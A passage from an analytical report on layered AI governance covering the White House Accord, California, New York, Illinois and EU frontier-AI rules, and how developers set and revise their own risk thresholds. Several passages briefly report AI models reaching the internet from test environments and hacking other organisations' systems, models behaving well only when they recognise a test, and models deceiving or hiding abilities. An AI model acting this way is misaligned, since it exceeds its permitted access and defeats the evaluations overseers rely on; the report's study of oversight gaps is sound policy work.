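# How layered AI governance fails: self-set thresholds, premature certification and scarce independent review

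## What the layers are and what each is supposed to do

Layered AI governance places several separate checks between an AI developer and the public, each meant to catch what the others miss. Some checks are run within the company, for example by a safety team or a board committee. Others are run by outside firms that audit or certify, or by the state. A prominent current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The signatories promised to apply four layers of controls and audits to their frontier models, meaning models at or near the current limit of capability.

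### The Accord

The text is one page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reprints most of it. The first layer is internal controls, through which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also keep its models from hacking into other systems. The second layer is an internal team that ensures the controls work and any problems they reveal are fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that the company brings in to assess the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three layers and must ensure that problems are fixed.

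The clause about hacking followed several incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

None of this is legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the signatories did not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, which tests to run, whether anyone publishes the results, or what the board committee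 must do when it hears of a serious problem. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that ignores the Accord faces no penalty, though the signatories wrote that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The Biden administration had brokered voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

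On 3 December 2026 the White House added dates, CNA (2026) reported. The companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

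The order is a little odd, because the auditor can start a month before the minimum standards are in place, and those standards are internal. An auditor who starts in early January can report whether the controls do what the company intended, but the Accord provides no external standard for judging whether the company intended enough.

### One claim on its way through the stack

The Accord is one version of a more general design. The parts of that design are easier to see if we follow a single claim, "this model is safe to release", from the developer's staff to the people who can stop the release.

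The first layer is a threshold, a line such as a capability, an amount of computation or a risk class. Models that cross it face stricter duties, including extra safeguards and outside scrutiny, while models below it ship with ordinary care. The decision depends on how many arithmetic operations the model's training took and how it scored on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Anyone who relies on that decision trusts that the line is set where the danger begins and that the testers uncovered everything the model can do. A dangerous model wrongly placed below the line may never reach the later layers.

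Once a model is classed as above the threshold, an assessor checks it against a standard, which is a written set of requirements and test methods for judging conformity. The standard lists the tests to run, the scores to reach and the records to keep. Anyone who follows it trusts that its writers knew what makes a model dangerous. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety policies, but it does not name any specific standards.

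The certifier or auditor then reviews the list and the company's evidence and issues a certificate or a report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets out this step in unusual detail. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls and explain the method. These reporting requirements don't oblige the auditor to test a model, so an auditor could meet all of them while accepting the developer's own test results as given.

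In the last step, people with the power to act, such as a board that can hold back a release or a regulator that can seek a fine, make a decision based on a report. They take most of the work behind the report on trust. In Illinois, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency see the audit report with the developer's redactions. *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a client alert in the *National Law Review*, says the state receives full reports, but the enrolled text provides for redacted ones. Decision-makers can also fail to use good information they receive. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

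The claim changes as it passes along the chain, from "this model is safe to release" to "our tests place the model at this level of risk", then "the company did what that level requires", then "an auditor found substantial compliance", and finally "the committee has no open issues before it". Each of the later statements can be true of a dangerous model. The chain is meant to provide assurance, which means producing evidence that lets an outsider rely on a claim about a system or an organisation. A reader who takes the last statement to mean the first has false assurance, which is confidence that a certificate, audit or review creates but its evidence does not support.

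### Who assesses whom

Assessors differ in how independent they are of what they assess. In self-assessment, the developer examines its own work. The Accord's first two layers are self-assessment. Strictly speaking, so is the fourth, because an independent director may have no ties to management but still sits on the company's own board.

A customer or partner can also assess a model, as when a bank tests one before building it into its services. Such an assessor has good reason to examine the risks to itself closely, but less reason to examine the risks to others. It may also rely on other people's checks. The National Law Review alert, for example, advises firms that buy AI to require audit summaries and prompt incident notices in their contracts.

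Third-party assessment is done by an outsider who is neither the developer nor a user of the product. Product testing specialists use the terms first-, second- and third-party assessment for the same distinctions. In this report, an independent reviewer must be outside the reviewed company and must also not depend on its approval. The Illinois statute only partly ensures this independence. It bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids any fee that depends on the result, but it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor.

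Audit, certification and accreditation are different acts, though people often use the words interchangeably. An audit examines an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that is often not public, and produces a set of findings, some of which may be unfavourable. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It therefore requires an existing standard, and it reduces the findings to a yes or a no. Accreditation is a formal judgement that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent.

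Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit". By signing, the auditor vouches for the audit but does not certify the model, so a company that advertised the signature as a safety certificate would be misdescribing it.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must first register with the state, describe their services, list any accreditations they hold and supply a standard operating procedure. A second, voluntary tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organisations" comes closer to accreditation. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Newsom later issued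 an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

### The binding rules in December 2026

Four laws place duties directly on the companies that build the most capable models. The table covers only the parts that apply to those models.

| Law | In force | Who sets the line | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | EU legislators (10²⁵ training operations); the Commission can add models | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | European Commission |
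| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State legislators decide who is covered; the developer defines dangerous capability | The developer | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | As in California | The developer | An office of the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | The developer; from 2028 also an annual third-party auditor | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for missing or false filings |

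The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Legislators set which models and developers the law covers, but each large developer decides how much capability makes a model a catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each large developer must publish a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards, and must describe in it the thresholds it uses to identify a catastrophic risk. The statutes define the harm as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level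 help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

A large developer in California breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or departs from its own framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Illinois also penalizes failure to get an audit and raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. For the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

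Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but the final version dropped that requirement and kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so what the Act requires in practice may still change.

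The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with certain duties delayed by a year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The statute delays the framework and audit duties until 2028, but not incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours. The National Law Review alert differs from the statute by including incident reporting among the delayed duties.

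The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to the model, test it and restrict its sale. Separate rules, on their own timetable, cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Providers assess their own systems for most of these uses. Some systems, including certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices, must instead be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before they may be sold.

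As of December 2026, none of the three state laws yet requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. If the companies keep to the Accord's dates, voluntary audits will start about a year before the first compulsory ones. Congress may change the requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, combines independent audits with a uniform national standard.

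### Why stack checks at all

The usual argument for layers comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another, each with holes that open, close and move. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, such as misreading a dial or skipping a step. Others are weaknesses that a designer or manager built into the system and that lie dormant for years. When a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

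Layering appeals in AI because nobody has a perfect test for a dangerous model, and on Reason's account nobody needs one if several mediocre checks are used in sequence. The layers also have different strengths. An internal team knows the model best but works for the people who want to ship it. Outside auditors are more independent but know less about the model. A board has authority over management, and a regulator can impose penalties that a company cannot ignore. The National Law Review analysis argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule about how to build a model, because the technology changes faster than the law.

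The Swiss cheese analogy holds only under three conditions. The first is that each layer applies when it should. A slice of cheese is always in place, but an audit or safeguard often applies only once a model crosses a threshold, so a model that stays below the threshold passes that layer unchecked.

Second, each layer must be able to detect the fault. An auditor who checks paperwork against a standard will find missing paperwork, but if the standard contains no test for the dangerous behaviour, even an honest and diligent auditor is unlikely to find it.

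The third condition is that the layers do not all miss the same faults. Reason's holes rarely line up because they arise for different reasons, and this independence makes a joint failure much less likely than a single one. The Accord weakens that independence because its internal team, auditor and board committee all look at one set of controls, or at reports about them. If those controls rely on an evaluation that a model can recognise as a test and behave well in, the internal team will find the controls running as intended, the auditor may well confirm it, and the committee will receive two clean reports even if the model misbehaves outside the test.

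## When a developer decides what counts as high-stakes

The developer that would bear the burden of stricter duties also has the most say over the threshold that triggers them, both in the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves and in the three state laws that rely on those frameworks. A threshold is self-set when the party bound by it defines it, measures it or can change it.

Even in good faith, a developer can influence the high-stakes threshold through how it words the threshold, which test it chooses, when it declares that a model has crossed it, and what duties follow. Anthropic's record has a clear example of each, largely because the company keeps a public log of its revisions.

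### Four ways to move the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework in force since 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for AI that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists. A footnote suggests that a small number means hundreds. If Anthropic changed that to dozens, the model would have to replace rarer expertise, and a model that meets the threshold today might no longer meet it, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Anthropic last revised this threshold in May 2026, to match more closely the danger it had in mind.

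The choice of test matters because a low score can come from a weak model or from a weak test. Anthropic (2026) describes a review of its first year under the policy, which ended in October 2024. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. In the same month it stopped using tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. That is a fair reason, but the change also lets the developer pick its tests after it has seen the model.

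On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice, it wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold.

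Anthropic changed one of its duties in May 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company first applied that standard later the same month. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a trick for bypassing the safeguards would bring this about more easily than a theft would, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic still decided what the standard required shortly before having to meet it.

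### What it costs to declare

A simple model shows why a developer might declare a system high-stakes too late, even with good tests. Suppose that declaring removes the danger but costs the company C in safeguards, delay and lost sales. If the company doesn't declare, the system causes a disaster with probability q. In a disaster, the company loses L and society as a whole, including the company, loses H.

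A company that considers only its own money declares when its expected loss from silence, q × L, is at least C, which means when q is at least C/L. Society is better off with a declaration when q is at least C/H.

Suppose declaring a system high-stakes costs the company $100 million (C), and a disaster would cost the company $1 billion (L) and society $20 billion (H). Declaring is then worthwhile for the company only if the chance of disaster is above 10%, while the threshold for society is 0.5%, because H is twenty times L. If a system has a 3% chance of disaster, staying silent costs the company $30 million on average and society $600 million. The company stays silent because $30 million is much less than the $100 million it would spend on declaring. Better measurement wouldn't change that decision, since the company would still stay silent if it knew the risk was exactly 3%.

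Liability increases L by making the company pay for harm to others, but the company can owe a fine for not declaring even when no disaster happens. If the fine is F and the chance of having to pay it is d, the company declares when q × L + d × F is at least C. The figures below apply these formulas to the same example.

| Rule | Company declares when the chance of disaster reaches |
|---|---|
| No liability to others, no fine | 10% |
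| A 25% chance of having to pay for all the harm to others | 1.7% |
| Certain liability for all the harm to others | 0.5% |
| $1 million fine, always imposed | 9.9% |
| $950 million fine, imposed one time in ten | 0.5% |

A fine of $1 million, California's maximum, barely changes where a company sets its threshold. Liability changes it a lot, but only if victims can prove that the AI caused the harm and the company has enough money to pay. A large fine requires someone other than the company to determine that a system crossed the threshold. It also backfires if the authorities can't tell dangerous systems from harmless ones. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of being fined, a fine of $1 billion or more would make it declare every system it builds high-stakes, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

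Companies can only estimate q, and a team that knows a "yes" will cost $100 million may ask for stronger evidence before saying yes than before saying no. The estimate can therefore come out low without anyone lying. The model also leaves out conscience and the reputation a company may earn by being careful.

The remaining variable to adjust is C. A company will declare sooner if declaring is less burdensome, but if it reduces the burden by weakening the safeguards that follow, the declaration also removes less of the danger. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy makes most sense as a bet on lowering C.

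### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

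The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened the exception to cover ordinary competition.

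The new policy separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The industry list is more demanding and includes security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list unilaterally. It intends a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public but non-binding goals and a risk report every three to six months to make up for some of what it dropped.

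Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic must then match them. Both depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unpublished work, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

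The stated reason for relaxing a promise is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race can make it at any time, so an outsider can't use it to tell a good reason from a convenient one.

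Anthropic slowed down later in 2026, though no rule plainly required it to. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Without the pause commitment, the company still paused, but it chose when to do so, for how long and on what conditions it would start again.

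### The line for automated AI research

The threshold revised most often concerns AI that does AI research. Version 2.2 set two such thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. A model crossed the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

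Version 3.0 kept only the upper threshold and dropped the requirement to produce the affirmative case, though the new risk reports may cover some of the same ground. It came out two weeks after Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming hard to place below the lower threshold. The timing looks bad, but a complete rewrite presumably took much longer than two weeks, and the company had told the public how uncertain its judgment was.

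Under the current text, a developer can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

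"Doubling" the pace of progress here means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. If developers use three times as much computation in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years in one would be an 81-fold gain (nine times nine), not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity is different and probably easier, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.1 made clear in April that productivity was not what counted.

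In July, version 3.4 also clarified whether the threshold would be crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed level because other sources of progress dried up. Anthropic decided that it would not, since the threshold is supposed to catch a runaway process. The company adds that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each clarification is defensible, but each came from the company that the threshold binds, while its models were approaching it.

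Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the first test of the new wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2, judged that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible.

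METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards "not crossed" for that date.

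The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than anyone can measure. METR's wider study of Anthropic, as summarised in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The study's baseline isn't identical to the policy's, but the same problem applies to both, because the evidence fits a company well short of the threshold as well as one well past it. The decision then depends on which answer the company gives when it doesn't know.

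In November, Anthropic changed its answer on whether it had met the threshold, in the documents for its share sale. Zinner traces the change through three versions of one passage. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and also said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

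The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Relying on forecasts also makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already been done. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

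The declaration appeared in a prospectus, which may matter because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out a material risk. Silence was more expensive there than in a blog post, so L in the model had gone up. C had also gone down since February, because a declaration no longer implied a pause. The sequence fits the model, but it would fit equally well if the company had simply reached the line in November and said so.

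### Who can call in an outsider

Version 3.4 requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the published version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Any one of four parties can decide this: the company's Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the chief executive, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees also see an unredacted copy and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

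The November declaration exposes a gap in this wording. Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of models it expects to build. The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, says this model does not meet it, though the company calls the assessment uncertain. If no existing model is highly capable, the first condition fails, and the strict trigger stays off even though the company has declared the threshold met. Elsewhere, the policy includes risk reports subject to review by at least one disinterested outsider among the company's plans at this threshold. The policy can therefore be read either way on whether outside review is required, and the officer in charge of it is responsible for interpreting it.

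The trust can bypass both conditions. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of all or part of any risk report, and Anthropic must then arrange one with a reviewer the trust approves. This is a real check because it doesn't depend on management admitting anything. Its weakness is that the review may be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewer thought.

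So far Anthropic has gone further than the trigger requires. METR examined the February risk report even though, by the company's own account, no model required an outside review at the time. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic then gave METR more access for the August round, but kept the right to redact what METR published and used it heavily. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

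Voluntary review has produced more criticism of Anthropic than mandatory review has, which is to the company's credit, but the company can end voluntary review whenever it likes. Anthropic says it keeps the mandatory trigger narrow because well-established organisations for this sort of review don't yet exist, and reviewers are indeed scarce.

### Should a company bind itself at all?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a post published alongside the new policy. He argued that the old thresholds put "distortive pressure" on risk assessment. Crossing the next threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason to find that its models had not crossed it. Under the declaration model, people who should have been asking only how dangerous a model was also had to consider what their answer would mean for the company.

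Karnofsky concludes that companies should have policies they can revise as they learn, and should be open about what they will and won't do alone. He argues in part that nobody can write good rules for AI several generations ahead. Anthropic (2026) makes the same point in its announcement of version 3.0, citing a RAND report in which the highest level of security for AI models is described as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. A company that had promised that level would have to stop, break its promise, or weaken its definition of the level until it could comply. Karnofsky also thought that sufficient regulation didn't look likely, so waiting for the law to bind everybody was unlikely to work.

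Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more positive one. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while reporting a high risk and proceeding anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They also expect some competitors to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise with an escape clause in a footnote. They think the risk reports and the roadmap are valuable additions, especially since the reports cover models that the company uses only internally.

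These critics still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest firmer promises that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety goals or board approval before deploying a model above a given capability. Neither would require Anthropic to stop while its rivals carried on.

Karnofsky is right about the incentive, and November's declaration is some evidence that developers make franker statements when the consequences are lighter. The benefit of that frankness is less clear. Two days after the filing, Zinner could report only the security and monitoring projects that the policy already planned, and that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A threshold of this kind gives outsiders an early warning but no longer acts as a brake, and a regulator or customer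 who still thinks it does has false assurance.

SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise in the policy is not automatically a breach of the law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance framework the weaker of the two documents and complains that it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53, strictly filtering biology questions and delaying the Mythos model. These actions are good evidence of the company's intentions so far, but they don't give anyone else a way to enforce its thresholds.

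### Declaring without proof

Anthropic departed from the declaration model in May 2025. It activated stricter safeguards for its newest model even though it could not show that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

Anthropic has since described the evidence as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model would help anyone build a weapon, so the results weren't convincing evidence of high risk either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such trials end.

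Two features of the case help explain why Anthropic acted. The policy then in force required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so doubt counted in favour of the safeguards. Anthropic also says that it could put the safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. A low C makes a company willing to declare at a low q, so the episode is stronger evidence against the cynical reading of the model than against the model itself. It is weaker evidence about what a company will do when the safeguards are ruinously expensive or would mean stopping. Other frameworks could at least copy the rule about doubt, because it doesn't require anyone to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold before the safeguards apply.

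### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements for a type of capability if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions provide some protection, particularly the announcement, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it can easily exceed a rival's safeguards if the rival has hardly any.

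A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to hold a company to its own safety framework. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, it treated a model as "high" in cybersecurity capability for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence, much as Anthropic had done with biology. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework then required further safeguards against the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not putting them in place.

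OpenAI denied this and told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework's wording was ambiguous, and the further safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods. Its indirect tests and internal experts had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI may have intended that meaning all along, but it wrote the sentence, explained it when a model came close to triggering it, chose the indirect tests and judged the results. To win a penalty under SB 53, the Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI violated a commitment that the company itself wrote and interprets differently. When a statute holds a company to its own promises, loosely worded promises are harder to enforce, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to write them that way.

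Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also relies on words. One of its thresholds for AI research applies when the use of a model has accelerated AI progress "substantially" from historical rates. Nobody can calculate how close a company is to that threshold, because "substantially" has no number attached. Anthropic's factor of 2 is hard to measure, but METR could still calculate 1.97 and say that the company was close.

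xAI went the other way in its framework of August 2025 and used test scores. Its models had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. They also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about biological and chemical weapons. Scores like these leave little room for argument about whether a model has passed, a virtue they share with the legal thresholds based on computation. They leave plenty of room for argument about the pass mark. A model that lied on 49% of the MASK questions would have met xAI's standard for honesty.

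## Legal thresholds that miss what they were meant to catch

A developer can't reword a threshold that is written into law. Anthropic changed or clarified its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026, but it can't change the number of training operations that makes a model a "frontier model" in California. Legal thresholds still have two problems. Legislators usually pick something easy to measure, such as computation, and its link to danger can weaken even if everybody is honest. When that happens, the measure needs updating. Many laws also let the regulated party decide which side of the line it is on, and because that party has an interest in the answer, somebody else needs to check for bias.

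### Why legislators count operations

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions. The usual rule of thumb for their total is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words in the training text). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

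A developer knows before training starts how many operations it will take, while evaluations need at least a partly trained model. The count also doesn't depend on how skilfully anyone tests the model. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a threshold based on computation exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, when outside estimates put the largest known models below that figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and Illinois use the same number, while EU legislators chose 10²⁵.

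In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They did not think it could determine how dangerous a model is or which safeguards it needs. Even in this limited role the filter is important, because nobody has a legal duty to look closely at a model that falls below the threshold.

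The threshold of 10²⁶ operations missed some worrying models from the start. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though other big developers would probably follow soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, but tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

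### The same ability for fewer operations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year also fell below the threshold, taking fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some models that advanced the frontier.

California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are later stages of training. Kaplan's figure includes them too, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems right, and one model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law. But if the company counts operations as the statute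 does, most of its 2026 releases were not frontier models in California, so the law did not require a transparency report before their release, though Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway.

If developers need only a sixth as much computation each year as the year before to get the same ability, what took 10²⁶ operations when the threshold was set takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵, a year later. The table adds a slower rate for comparison.

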